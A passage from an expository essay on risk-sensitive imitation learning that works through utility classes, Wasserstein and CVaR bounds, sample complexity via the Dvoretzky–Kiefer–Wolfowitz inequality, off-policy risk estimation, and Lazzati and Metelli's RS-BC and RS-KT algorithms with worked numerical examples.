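demonstrations the expected total variation distance is still at least 1/(2e), about 0.18. This holds for any learning algorithm, even one that knows the transition probabilities and the reward exactly. With 11 states and 10 steps, N is 999,999,999.

In the proof, the expert plays the same action at every step but the last, while the environment moves at random among S − 1 states. The expert's last action may depend in any way on the entire sequence of states so far. There are (S − 1)^(H − 1) such sequences, all equally likely. After N demonstrations, each sequence has a probability of at least 1/e of never having appeared, and the learner can only guess the last action for sequences that have not appeared.

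The argument so far concerns trajectories, but different trajectories might still have the same return. To prevent that, Lazzati and Metelli give each combination of state, action and step a reward equal to a different power of ten. The digits of the return then identify the whole trajectory, so a wrong guess in the last step always produces the wrong return.

With 11 states, 10 steps and two actions, the reward in the last step is never more than 10⁻²²⁰, so guessing the expert's last action wrongly changes the return by at most that amount. The guess can matter only if the utility differs noticeably between returns that agree to more than 200 decimal places. For a Lipschitz utility with any reasonable L, an imitator that errs only in the last step loses almost no expected utility, even if it errs there every time.

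The theorem is not a reason to reject increasing bounded utilities, however. Each wrong guess affects one sequence, which has probability one in a billion, and the guesses change the cumulative distribution function on small intervals that don't overlap, so F_π and F_E never differ by more than one in a billion. In general, the cumulative distribution function of a sample approaches the true one at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of possible returns.

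The better reason for preferring Lipschitz utilities to increasing bounded ones is that they tolerate approximation. To keep policies small enough to store, Lazzati and Metelli round every reward to the nearest point on a grid. With grid spacing θ, rounding changes a return by at most Hθ/2. This changes an L-Lipschitz utility by at most LHθ/2, but could drop a threshold utility from its maximum to its minimum. Small errors in estimating rewards can have the same effects. Lazzati and Metelli also need the Lipschitz assumption in their work on learning utilities, because they store a utility as a list of its values at grid points and have to know that it changes little between them.

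Total variation has a further statistical problem when returns vary continuously. A sample has finitely many points, and a continuous distribution gives those points probability zero, so the total variation distance between the sample and its source is 1 however large the sample is. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that this way of estimating total variation fails, while the corresponding estimate of the Wasserstein distance converges.

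### How large L should be

L is meaningful only once the scale of U is fixed, because multiplying a utility by ten also multiplies L by ten. With U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H, the average slope is 1, so a unit of return can be worth at most L times the average unit.

On this scale L can't be less than 1, and L = 1 allows only the risk-neutral utility, U(x) = x. Since U(0) = 0 and the slope is at most 1, U(x) ≤ x. Since U(H) = H, the same slope bound gives H − U(x) ≤ H − x, so U(x) ≥ x. A guarantee for the class with L = 1 therefore concerns only expected returns.

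The class grows quickly as L increases. When H = 10, the same two inequalities require U(5) to lie between 10 − 5L and 5L. With L = 1.2 the range is 4 to 6, which allows only mild attitudes to risk. With L = 2 it is 0 to 10, which allows every possible attitude to the choice between 5 for certain and a fair coin toss between 0 and 10.

Choices of this kind can show when L is too small. Suppose the expert accepts a sure return of c instead of the coin toss. Then U(c) ≥ 5, and since U(c) ≤ Lc, L ≥ 5/c. If the expert would accept 2.5, L must be at least 2, and if the expert would accept 1, L must be at least 5. If the expert turns down a sure c for the coin toss, then L ≥ 5/(10 − c).

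No finite list of choices gives an upper bound on the slope of U, because U could always have a short steep stretch between two returns that never came up. Choosing a bound therefore requires some judgement about the task. This is easier when the possible returns are far apart. If all rewards are 0 or 1, returns are whole numbers, and one can replace U by straight lines between its values at whole numbers without changing any policy's expected utility. An increasing U with values between 0 and H then never needs a slope above H. So L = H covers every increasing utility in such a problem, including thresholds, although the guarantee is weak because L is so large.

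A larger L requires the imitator to match the expert more closely. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the imitator has to be within 0.05 of the expert in Wasserstein distance W when L = 2, but within 0.01 when L = 10, which takes more demonstrations. The learner doesn't have to choose L in advance, because the policy that minimises W is the same for every L. An imitator at a distance of 0.05 has a shortfall of at most 0.05L for every L, so whoever relies on it can decide afterwards which L to assume.

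For H = 10, the square-root utility is U(x) = √(10x), which has no finite L. If no return under either policy is below 1, this doesn't matter, since the slope from there on is at most √10/2 ≈ 1.58. Otherwise a weaker bound is available. Two square roots never differ by more than the square root of the difference, so matching returns by rank and applying Jensen's inequality gives

|J_U(π_E) − J_U(π)| ≤ √(10W).

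A distance of 0.01 guarantees a gap of at most 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a 2-Lipschitz utility. Halving the first bound requires dividing the distance by four. The gap still goes to zero as the distance does, which is not guaranteed for a threshold utility.

### The worst outcomes

Not everyone expresses risk through expected utility. In finance, a popular alternative is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For returns, the CVaR at level α is the average return in the worst fraction α of episodes:

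CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫_0^α Q(u) du.

Lazzati and Metelli show that if two return distributions are within ε of each other in Wasserstein distance, their CVaRs at level α differ by at most ε/α. This follows from matching by rank. The CVaRs differ by at most 1/α times the area between Q_E and Q_π from 0 to α, and that area is at most W, the whole area between the two curves.

The factor 1/α can't be improved. Suppose the expert always returns 5, and the imitator returns 5 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the other 5%. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 · 5 = 0.25. At α = 0.05, the expert's CVaR is 5 and the imitator's is 0, a difference of exactly 0.25/0.05. An imitator can therefore have a small Wasserstein distance from the expert and still do much worse than the expert in its worst episodes. To guarantee a given limit on the CVaR loss in the worst 1% of episodes from the distance alone, the distance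 must be a hundred times smaller than that limit.

There is also a connection with Lipschitz utilities. CVaR equals the largest value, over all c, of the expected utility

E[c − max(c − G, 0)/α].

For each c, the utility in the brackets has slope 1/α below c and slope 0 above it, so it is 1/α-Lipschitz. Changing the return distribution by ε therefore changes each of these expected utilities, and their maximum, by at most ε/α. Ávila Pires and colleagues use essentially this formula, which they credit to Bäuerle and Ott, to optimise CVaR by choosing c and then maximising an expected utility.

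Earlier algorithms for risk-sensitive imitation, as Lazzati and Metelli describe them, match the expert's mean and its CVaR at one chosen level. A Wasserstein distance of at most ε bounds the difference in CVaR at every level, and the difference in variance by 4Hε. The variance bound is rather loose, since it allows a difference of up to 2 when H = 10 and ε = 0.05.

### Asking only that the imitator do no worse

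An increasing utility does not penalize the imitator where its returns are higher than the expert's. The extreme case is first-order stochastic dominance. One return distribution dominates another if its cumulative distribution function is nowhere higher, so that a return drawn from it is at least as likely to exceed any given target. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) cites a 1969 theorem by Hadar and Russell that this condition holds exactly when the first distribution has at least as high an expected utility under every non-decreasing utility.

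If the imitator's return distribution dominates the expert's, the imitator has no shortfall under any increasing utility, even one that is steep or has jumps. The road that always returns 6 dominates the safe route, even though the Wasserstein distance between them is 1. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that matching two distributions and ordering them are distinct requirements.

If the expert is already optimal, no policy with a different return distribution can dominate it, because that policy would have a higher expected utility under every strictly increasing U, including the expert's own. But the area A in which F_π is above F_E measures how far the imitator is from dominating the expert. By the earlier integral, the imitator's shortfall is at most L · A under every increasing L-Lipschitz utility.

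This can be a much better guarantee than L · W. Suppose the expert always returns 5 and the imitator returns 4.9 or 10 with equal probability. The Wasserstein distance is ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 5 = 2.55, so with L = 2 the bound is 5.1. The area that counts against the imitator is only 0.05, so the bound based on it is 0.1. A very cautious expert could still prefer the certain 5, but would lose at most 0.1 in expected utility by taking the imitator's returns instead.

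Wu and colleagues use the same kind of area in the opposite direction and for a different purpose. They don't know the reward, so they look for one under which the expert comes as close as possible to dominating the learner. In a test on a simulated running robot with a risk-averse expert, they replaced this objective with matching means and left the rest of the method unchanged. On a scale where the worst variant scored 0 and the full method scored 1, the altered method scored 0.22. This is only one task, but it is the kind of failure we would expect from the first row of the table.

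## Estimating the expert's returns from a finite number of demonstrations

To stay close to the expert's return distribution, the learner has to estimate it from N recorded episodes. If it knows the reward, it can add up the rewards in each episode to get the returns G₁, …, G_N. The estimated cumulative distribution function, F̂(x), is the fraction of these returns that are at most x, and the estimated expected utility is the average

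Ĵ_U = (U(G₁) + … + U(G_N))/N.

How large must N be for this average to lie within ε of the expert's true expected utility, J_U(π_E), for every U in the class?

### One utility, fixed in advance

For a single utility with values between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. The average of N independent draws differs from its expectation by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²/H²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

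N = H² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

With H = 10, an error of ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, this is 737.8, so 738 demonstrations are enough.

The inequality assumes that the episodes are independent and come from one unchanging policy. It doesn't apply if the expert improves with practice, or if someone deletes the failures from the recordings.

It also assumes that U was fixed before anyone saw the data. A uniform guarantee must cover utilities chosen afterward, because the worst utility for a policy may depend on the sample the learner used to compute that policy. For example, if returns vary continuously and U can be any function with values between 0 and 10, some U equals 10 at exactly the recorded returns and 0 everywhere else, so the estimated expected utility is 10 and the true expected utility is 0.

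The learner therefore needs uniform convergence, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup_{U∈𝒰} |Ĵ_U − J_U(π_E)| ≤ ε.

For a list of K utilities, we can allow each estimate to fail with probability at most δ/K, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ). In the example, 20 utilities require 1,337 demonstrations and 1,000 utilities require 2,120. The number grows slowly with K, but this argument gives no finite number for an infinite class, so that case needs a different argument.

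### Every increasing utility at once

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in the whole cumulative distribution function:

P(sup_x |F̂(x) − F_E(x)| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²).

For one fixed x, each episode contributes a 1 if its return is at most x and a 0 otherwise, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and gives the same right-hand side. Requiring the bound to hold for all x at once does not weaken it. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, recounts that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this type in 1956 and that Massart found the best possible constant in 1990.

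Reeve obtains this improvement by using one failure probability for all values of x. His proof considers x moving from right to left. If m of the recorded returns are at most x, then each of these m is also at most a smaller value y with probability F_E(y)/F_E(x), regardless of the returns above x. Reeve uses this to construct a non-negative quantity that has expectation 1 at every x and becomes large whenever F̂ rises far above F_E. By Doob's maximal inequality, the probability that this quantity reaches 1/δ at any x is at most δ. The factor of 2 in the inequality accounts for errors in the other direction.

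It is a short step from here to increasing utilities with values between 0 and H. As in the previous section, only thresholds need checking, and for a threshold the error in expected utility is H times the error in the probability of falling short of it. Hence

|Ĵ_U − J_U(π_E)| ≤ H · sup_x |F̂(x) − F_E(x)|

for all increasing U simultaneously. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives N = H² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) again. The 738 demonstrations that Hoeffding's inequality requires for one utility are enough for every increasing utility with that range.

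This argument is not taken from the papers and does not use a Lipschitz condition. Because returns are single numbers, a threshold utility is as easy to estimate as a linear one. For example, 738 recorded trips are enough to estimate the driver's probability of reaching the gate in time to within five percentage points, for every possible closing time at once. The Lipschitz condition is needed later, when a policy reproduces the returns only approximately, for instance because rewards are rounded.

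The imitator's error can be twice the estimate's. A policy with exactly the estimated return distribution would have a shortfall of at most 0.5, but usually no such policy exists. The expert's policy is within 0.05 of F̂ everywhere, so the policy closest to F̂ is too. That policy can therefore be 0.1 from the expert's, which allows a shortfall of 1. Lowering that bound to 0.5 takes 2,952 demonstrations.

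Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use the same inequality to analyse probabilistic models by simulation. Whenever the bound on the cumulative distribution function holds, their bounds on quantiles, CVaR and other summaries hold too, so one failure probability covers them all. In a model with 17 billion states, 100 simulations put the CVaR at level 0.3 between 4.56 and 10.14, and 1,000 simulations narrowed this to between 7.28 and 9.21. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of states. They could bound the mean only from below, because they assumed no upper limit on the total reward and a rare, enormous reward could be missing from the sample. When returns lie between 0 and H, the mean can also be bounded from above.

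The inequality is loose in the tails because it allows the same error everywhere. If all 738 recorded returns are at least 5, it still allows a 5% chance of a return below 5. A direct calculation lowers that limit to 0.41%, since with a chance that high, fewer than 5% of datasets of this size would contain no such return. Reeve also proves a bound that tightens where F_E is close to 0 or 1, but it includes a logarithmic factor if it has to hold for every x.

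### Utilities that can also decrease

For a utility that rises and falls, the error is at most V · sup_x |F̂(x) − F_E(x)|, where V is the total amount by which U rises and falls between 0 and H. This follows from the integral for expected utility in the previous section, since V is the integral of |U′|. An increasing utility with values from 0 to H has V = H, however steep it is. An L-Lipschitz utility has V of at most LH, so a guarantee for all of them needs

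N = L²H² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

In the example, this is 2,952 demonstrations for L = 2 and 73,778 for L = 10. Lazzati and Metelli use an equivalent argument in their work on return distributions. They bound the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true distributions by H times the largest error in the cumulative distribution function, then apply the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

Most of the factor L² comes from the scale of the utility. The utility U(x) = 2x ranges from 0 to 20, so Hoeffding's inequality also requires 2,952 demonstrations for this utility alone. For U(x) = −2|x − 5|, the values span only 10 units, but V is 20. Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 demonstrations for this utility, while the bound through the cumulative distribution function requires four times as many. A learner that only has to handle increasing utilities with values between 0 and H can ignore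 L at this stage.

Chávez and Li (2026) also obtain a factor of L² in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, where the data are sampled transitions instead of complete episodes. Evaluating an L-Lipschitz function of the total cost over T stages takes on the order of SAT³L²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. The count depends on the size of the environment because they estimate a separate distribution for each state and action. Recorded returns avoid this dependence because the learner only needs the distribution of a single number.

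### Covering the class with finitely many utilities

A more general proof of uniform convergence replaces the infinite class with a finite list of functions chosen so that every utility in the class is within γ of one on the list. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number of the class at scale γ.

For L-Lipschitz functions on [0, H] with U(0) = 0, one can construct a list explicitly. (The construction is standard, and the calculation below is not taken from the papers.) Divide the interval into cells of width γ/L, and consider the functions that start at 0 and have slope L or −L throughout each cell. Each function rises or falls by γ in every cell. With LH/γ cells there are

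2^(LH/γ)

of them, rounding the exponent up if necessary.

The approximation to a given U goes up or down by γ in each cell, whichever ends closer to U. If the approximation is within γ of U at the start of a cell, then U ends the cell at most 2γ from the approximation's starting value, because U changes by at most γ across the cell. Moving by γ in the better direction therefore leaves a gap of at most γ at the end. Inside the cell, the approximation is as steep as U is allowed to be, so the signed difference between them never changes direction and stays between its values at the two ends. The approximation is therefore within γ of U everywhere.

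Now apply Hoeffding's inequality to every function on the list. Replacing U by its approximation changes both the estimated and the true expected utility by at most γ. With γ = ε/4, these changes use up half of the permitted error and leave ε/2 for the sampling error, so it is enough to have

N = (2L²H²/ε²) · [ln(2/δ) + (4LH/ε)·ln 2].

For H = 10, L = 2, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the list has 2^160 functions and N is about 367,000, compared with 2,952 from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. N also grows faster as ε shrinks, like 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε², because the logarithm of the covering number grows like 1/ε. Chaining, a refinement that combines covers at many scales, recovers 1/ε² in this setting. The advantage of covering numbers is that they also work for functions of many variables, so returns don't have to be single numbers.

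Lazzati and Metelli's earlier work on learning utilities has a similar increase in the number of demonstrations. Ignoring logarithms, they need on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations to test whether one utility is compatible with the expert's behaviour in one environment, and H⁴L²/ε⁴ to test a whole class of L-Lipschitz utilities. The extra factor, H²L²/ε², is up to a constant the number of grid points at which they store a utility. This factor is 1,600 in the running example. But their utilities are all increasing, with values between 0 and H, so by the argument above H²/ε² demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's expected utility under all of them. The extra factor in the number of expert demonstrations therefore seems to result from their proof rather than from the problem itself.

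### How quickly the error can fall

At any x, F̂(x) is an average of N zeros and ones, so its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√N). Integrating over the range of returns shows that the expected Wasserstein distance between the recorded and true distributions is at most H/(2√N), which is 0.18 for H = 10 and N = 738.

In general it can't be much smaller. Suppose the expert takes the risky route, which returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The Wasserstein distance between the sample and the truth is then 10 times the difference between the observed share of heads and ½. On average this is about 4/√N, or 0.15 for 738 demonstrations. Bobkov and Ledoux (2020), in *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances*, study these rates in detail, with lower as well as upper bounds. They describe 1/√N as the standard rate and find slower ones for some distributions.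 (The slower rates are not a concern here, because returns lie between 0 and H.)

The limit applies to every estimate based on the returns alone. N tosses can't reliably distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + 1/(4√N), but the corresponding return distributions are H/(4√N) apart. Any such estimate must therefore be off by order H/√N for at least one of the two coins.

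A simulation by Lazzati and Metelli fits this rate closely. They generated 50 random problems with 300 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the expert's true and estimated return distributions.

| Demonstrations | Average error of the estimate | H/(2√N) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.169 | 0.559 |
| 80 | 0.080 | 0.280 |
| 300 | 0.043 | 0.144 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.079 |
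| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.025 |

The error is roughly 30% of the upper bound at every sample size.

These lower bounds concern estimation, and imitation can be easier. A learner that knows the coin is fair and that the expert never randomises can work out the expert's return distribution after seeing the expert choose the risky route once. Lazzati and Metelli believe that the 1/ε² rate is also right for their imitation algorithm when the environment is known, but they list the lack of lower bounds as a limitation of their analysis.

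The 1/√N rate depends on returns being one-dimensional, which makes it possible to match samples by rank. Bobkov and Ledoux note in later work on matching problems that two dimensions is the critical case. Rates are worse above two dimensions, which matters when states are continuous.

### Estimating the returns of a policy that nobody has run

The same reasoning works when the data come from a different policy. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) use records of an old policy to evaluate a new one in problems with one decision per round, such as choosing a treatment after seeing a patient's test results. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, the recorded reward gets a weight of 3. To estimate the cumulative distribution function at x, they add the weights of all rewards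 up to x, divide by the number of records, n, and cap the result at 1.

If no weight exceeds w, Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

w · √(8 ln(4/δ)/n)

at every x. When the two policies are the same, w = 1 and the bound has the form of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, but with a much larger constant. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 14,023 records instead of 738. Weights of up to 3 multiply the count by nine.

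From this one estimate they bound a whole collection of risk measures simultaneously. They call a risk measure ρ L-Lipschitz if

|ρ(F) − ρ(G)| ≤ L · sup_x |F(x) − G(x)|

for any two cumulative distribution functions F and G. "Lipschitz" here describes how strongly the risk measure reacts to a change in the cumulative distribution function, and not how steep a utility is. Other authors measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, among them Prashanth (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) also defines Lipschitz risk measures this way. The table shows how much the choice matters for returns between 0 and H.

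| Quantity | Constant for the largest CDF error | Constant for the Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | H | 1 |
| CVaR, worst fraction α | H/α | 1/α |
| Variance | 3H² | 4H |
| Expected utility, U is L-Lipschitz | LH | L |
| Expected utility, U is increasing from 0 to H | H | none in general |
| Median | none | none |

The median has no Lipschitz constant because it can jump. If returns are 1 or 2 with equal probability, the median is 1 under the usual definition, but moving even a little probability from 1 to 2 makes it 2.

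(The two papers by Huang and colleagues give different constants for CVaR. For rewards between 0 and D, the 2021 paper has D/α and its 2022 successor has D/(1 − α). The second fits their definition, in which α is the fraction of outcomes that the average leaves out.)

Bounds that rely on a single worst-case constant are often loose. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) calls them "far from optimal". For the CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes with H = 10, the constant is 200, so a CDF error of 0.05 allows a CVaR error of 10, the entire range of returns. Computing the CVaR at the upper and lower edges of the confidence band, as Budde and colleagues do, is better. If all 738 recorded returns are 5, this gives an interval from 0 to 5. The lower end is still uninformative, because a CDF error of 0.05 allows one episode in twenty to have a return of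 0.

Reweighting needs many more episodes when each episode contains several decisions. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the weights from all the steps of an episode. Suppose the old policy tossed a coin between two actions on each of ten steps, and the new policy is deterministic. Only one recorded episode in 1,024 agrees with the new policy on all ten steps. That episode gets a weight of 1,024, and the others get 0. The paper shows that for large n the error is of order √(E[w²]/n), where w is now the weight of a whole episode, and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Here E[w²] = 1,024, so the learner needs about a thousand times as many episodes as it would if it could run the new policy itself. Demonstrations are the most efficient data for estimating the expert's own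 returns, because every weight is 1.

A model of the rewards can reduce the amount of data needed. Huang and colleagues use the model's predictions as a baseline and correct them with the weighted data. In their 2021 experiments, on a dataset where the model was fairly accurate, this combined method needed about a tenth as much data as reweighting alone. On a second dataset, where the model was poor at first, the combined method did worse than reweighting until there was enough data to improve the model.

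## Computing the imitating policy when the reward is known

After estimating the expert's return distribution, the learner still needs a policy whose returns follow that distribution. This policy may have to depend on the history, even in very small problems.

In a three-step example, a fair coin first sends the agent to one of two states. At the second step, one state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, whatever the agent does. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent picks a reward of 0 or 1. The expert picks 1 after getting 0, and 0 after getting 1, so its return is always 1.

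A Markovian policy can't do this, because the final state is the same in both cases. It can only pick 1 with some fixed probability q.

| Return | Expert | Markovian policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − q)/2 |
| 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 2 | 0 | q/2 |

Whatever q is, half of the probability lies at distance 1 from the expert's return, so every Markovian policy is at a Wasserstein distance of exactly 0.5 from the expert. More demonstrations can't reduce this distance. Lazzati and Metelli use this example to prove Proposition 3.2 of their work on return distributions. They also point out that earlier algorithms for risk-sensitive imitation return only Markovian policies.

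However, a Markovian policy that always picks 1 gets a return of 1 or 2 with equal probability. That is better than a guaranteed return of 1 under every strictly increasing utility, so the expert isn't optimal under any of them, and the distance of 0.5 comes entirely from returns higher than the expert's. Matching the expert in both directions can therefore be a stricter requirement than anyone needs. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) similarly points out that a learner needn't match the demonstrator's distribution to match its reward. In one of its examples, the learner can get the maximum reward without any demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations would be enough to match one particular optimal demonstrator.

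Memory can also matter when the expert is optimal. In the earlier €1,000 example, an expert with a square-root utility takes the sure €50 when it starts with nothing and gambles when it already has €1,000. If both starting points are equally likely, its expected utility is 19.92. The best Markovian policy always takes the sure money and gets 19.74, so a learner restricted to Markovian policies does worse than the expert however well it knows the expert's returns.

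### Adding the running total to the state

The remedy is to let the policy choose its action at step h based on both the current state s and the total reward g collected so far. Such a policy is Markovian in an enlarged problem whose states are the pairs (s, g). This enlargement is standard in risk-sensitive planning. Lazzati and Metelli cite work by Bäuerle, Ott and Rieder showing that such policies are generally enough to optimise an expected utility or a CVaR.

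For imitation, the expert needn't be optimal or follow a policy of this kind. Define the imitator's probability of taking action a as the expert's own frequency,

π_h(a | s, g) = P(expert is in s with total g at step h and takes a) / P(expert is in s with total g at step h).

Where the denominator is zero, the imitator picks an action uniformly at random. Lemma 4.1 states that this policy has exactly the same return distribution as the expert.

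The proof is by induction on the step. At the start, both agents are in the same state with a total of 0. Suppose that at step h they have the same joint distribution over states and totals. Since the imitator chooses actions with the expert's frequencies, they also have the same joint distribution over states, totals and actions. These three determine the next total and the probabilities of the next state, so the joint distributions over states and totals also match at step h + 1. After the last step, the total is the return, so both agents have the same return distribution.

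The expert's choices may depend on anything else in the history. Suppose two routes lead to the same junction with the same running total, and the driver turns left after one route and right after the other. Whichever route it took, the imitator turns left as often as the driver does overall at that junction with that total. It produces some trajectories that the driver never would, but its returns have exactly the same distribution as the driver's. The two therefore have the same expected utility under every utility function, including one with a threshold.

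Lazzati and Metelli show that the same argument works for other summaries of the past, if the current summary, state and action determine the next summary. For example, a policy could also track the lowest running total so far, which would matter to an investor whose balance must never fall below some level.

### Rounding the rewards

The drawback is that there may be very many running totals. If every history has its own total, as in the example where the digits of the return identify the trajectory, there are on the order of (SA)^(H − 1) totals. For 11 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this is about 1.2 trillion, and a policy that depends on the total is no easier to store than one that depends on the whole history.

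Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to the nearest multiple of θ before adding it to the total. The totals then lie on a grid with about H/θ points. With θ = 0.05 and 10 steps there are at most 201 totals, and a table for 11 states and 2 actions needs at most 44,220 entries. The environment still gives the true rewards, and only the policy's memory uses the rounded ones.

Rounding can merge cases that the expert distinguishes. Suppose the second step of the three-step problem gives a reward of 0 or 0.2, and the expert then picks whichever of the two rewards brings the return to 0.2. (This variant isn't in the paper.) With θ = 0.5, both running totals round to 0. The imitator can't tell them apart, so it picks 0.2 half of the time in either case. Its returns are 0, 0.2 and 0.4 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, a distribution at distance 0.1 from the expert's. With θ = 0.2, the rewards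 are on the grid and the imitator matches the expert's return distribution exactly.

By Lemma 4.2, if the imitator uses the expert's frequencies given the rounded total, the Wasserstein distance between the expert's and imitator's true returns is at most Hθ. Their rounded returns have the same distribution by Lemma 4.1, and going from rounded to true returns adds at most Hθ/2 for the expert and Hθ/2 for the imitator. In the example, the bound is 1.5, while the actual distance is only 0.1.

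These bounds assume that rounding moves no reward by more than θ/2, which is guaranteed only if 1/θ is a whole number. With θ = 0.35, for instance, the grid stops at 0.7, so a reward of 1 moves by 0.3, which exceeds the limit of 0.175. Reducing θ slightly until 1/θ is a whole number avoids the problem.

### RS-BC: counting what the expert did

The simplest algorithm, which Lazzati and Metelli call RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning), estimates the expert's frequencies directly from the demonstrations. It takes the demonstrations, the reward function and θ as inputs, and doesn't need the transition probabilities.

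Its first line goes through the demonstrations and counts how often the expert took action a at step h in state s with rounded total g. Call this count M_h(s, g, a). The second line turns the counts into a policy,

π̂_h(a | s, g) = M_h(s, g, a) / Σ_a′ M_h(s, g, a′),

or picks uniformly among the actions if the combination of step, state and total never occurred. The third line returns the policy. Leaving out g would turn this into ordinary behaviour cloning.

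In the original three-step problem, RS-BC copies the expert perfectly once the demonstrations include both results of the coin toss. With five demonstrations, this has a 94% chance of happening. If only one result has appeared, the imitator picks at random after the unseen one, and its distance from the expert is 0.25.

Theorem 4.3 covers the general case. With θ = ε/(4H), the imitator is within ε of the expert in Wasserstein distance with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is of the order of

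S H⁶ ln(1/δ) · (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε³,

up to further logarithms.

The large powers come from the number of cases the expert has to demonstrate. The grid has at most K = 4SH³/ε combinations of step, state and rounded total. With N demonstrations, the estimated action probabilities have a total error of the order of √(HKA/N), when errors are weighted by how often the expert visits each combination and summed over the steps. This total bounds how much the probabilities of the rounded returns can differ between the imitator and the expert. Because returns span a range of at most H, the resulting Wasserstein distance is at most H times this difference, so H · √(HKA/N) must be of the order of ε. Solving for N gives a number of demonstrations of the order of SAH⁶/ε³.

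This argument bounds the total variation distance between the rounded returns. Matching the original returns in total variation could take exponentially many demonstrations, but rounding avoids this because the number of combinations then grows only polynomially.

The guarantee is far too pessimistic to use for planning a data collection. For 2 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 300 billion demonstrations. In simulated problems of this size, RS-BC had an average error of 0.081 after 20. (These problems are random, and the theorem covers the worst case, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of ten billion.)

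For ordinary imitation, the best bound that Lazzati and Metelli cite grows like SAH³/ε². They conjecture that the extra factor of 1/ε, which comes from the finer grid needed for higher accuracy, is unavoidable, but they have no lower bound. The factor H⁶ may well be too large.

RS-BC also works if nobody has written down the reward function, provided that the demonstrations record each reward. Computing the counts requires only the rewards of state-action pairs that the expert visited.

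### RS-KT: planning to match the returns

RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transition) needs the transition probabilities and the whole reward function to plan a policy. It first adds up the rounded rewards in each demonstration and records the fraction of demonstrations with each return. It then searches the policies that depend on the step, state and rounded total so far, and returns one whose rounded return distribution is as close as possible to the recorded distribution in Wasserstein distance.

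The search on the second line looks difficult, because the probability of a return is a sum of products of action probabilities from different steps. It becomes a linear program, the minimisation of a linear expression under linear constraints, if one searches over occupancy measures instead. Let d_h(s, g, a) be the probability that at step h the agent is in state s with total g and takes action a. The constraints are:

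- At step 1, all the probability is on the starting state with a total of 0.
- At each later step, the probability of being in state s with total g equals the probability that flows into it. A previous combination (s′, g′, a′) contributes d_{h−1}(s′, g′, a′) · p_{h−1}(s | s′, a′) if its rounded reward brings the total from g′ to g, and nothing otherwise.
- The probability of return g is the sum of d_H(s, g′, a) over all combinations in the last step whose rounded reward brings the total from g′ to g.

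Let x(g) be the imitator's cumulative probability at g minus the recorded one. The Wasserstein distance is θ times the sum of |x(g)| over the grid. The program removes the absolute values by adding a variable t(g) for each grid point, with −t(g) ≤ x(g) ≤ t(g), and minimising the sum of the t(g). The policy is then d_h(s, g, a) divided by its sum over actions.

In the three-step problem, the whole program comes down to two numbers. Let u be the probability of picking 1 after getting 0, and v the probability of picking 1 after getting 1. Every recorded return is 1. The imitator returns 0 with probability (1 − u)/2 and 2 with probability v/2, so the distance is

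(1 − u)/2 + v/2.

The minimum distance is 0, at u = 1 and v = 0, which is the expert's policy. A Markovian policy must have u = v, and then the distance is ½ whatever their value. In larger problems, requiring the same action probabilities for every total would introduce products of unknowns. Lazzati and Metelli suspect that convex optimisation can't find the best Markovian policy, so adding memory probably makes the computation easier.

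### Why the number of states drops out

RS-KT found the right policy in this example from the fact that the return is always 1, which a single demonstration is enough to suggest, while RS-BC had to see both results of the coin toss. In general, RS-KT uses the demonstrations only to estimate the distribution of the return, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in that estimate without reference to states or actions. The learner doesn't have to see what the expert does in rare states, because it can work out from the reward and the transition probabilities which policies would produce the recorded returns.

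Theorem 4.4 states that with θ = ε/(7H), the policy is within ε of the expert in Wasserstein distance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N = 8H² ln(2/δ)/ε².

(The printed proof ends with 2 in place of 8, but its constants give 8.) For H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 11,805 demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. If the solver stops early, the amount by which it misses the minimum adds to ε.

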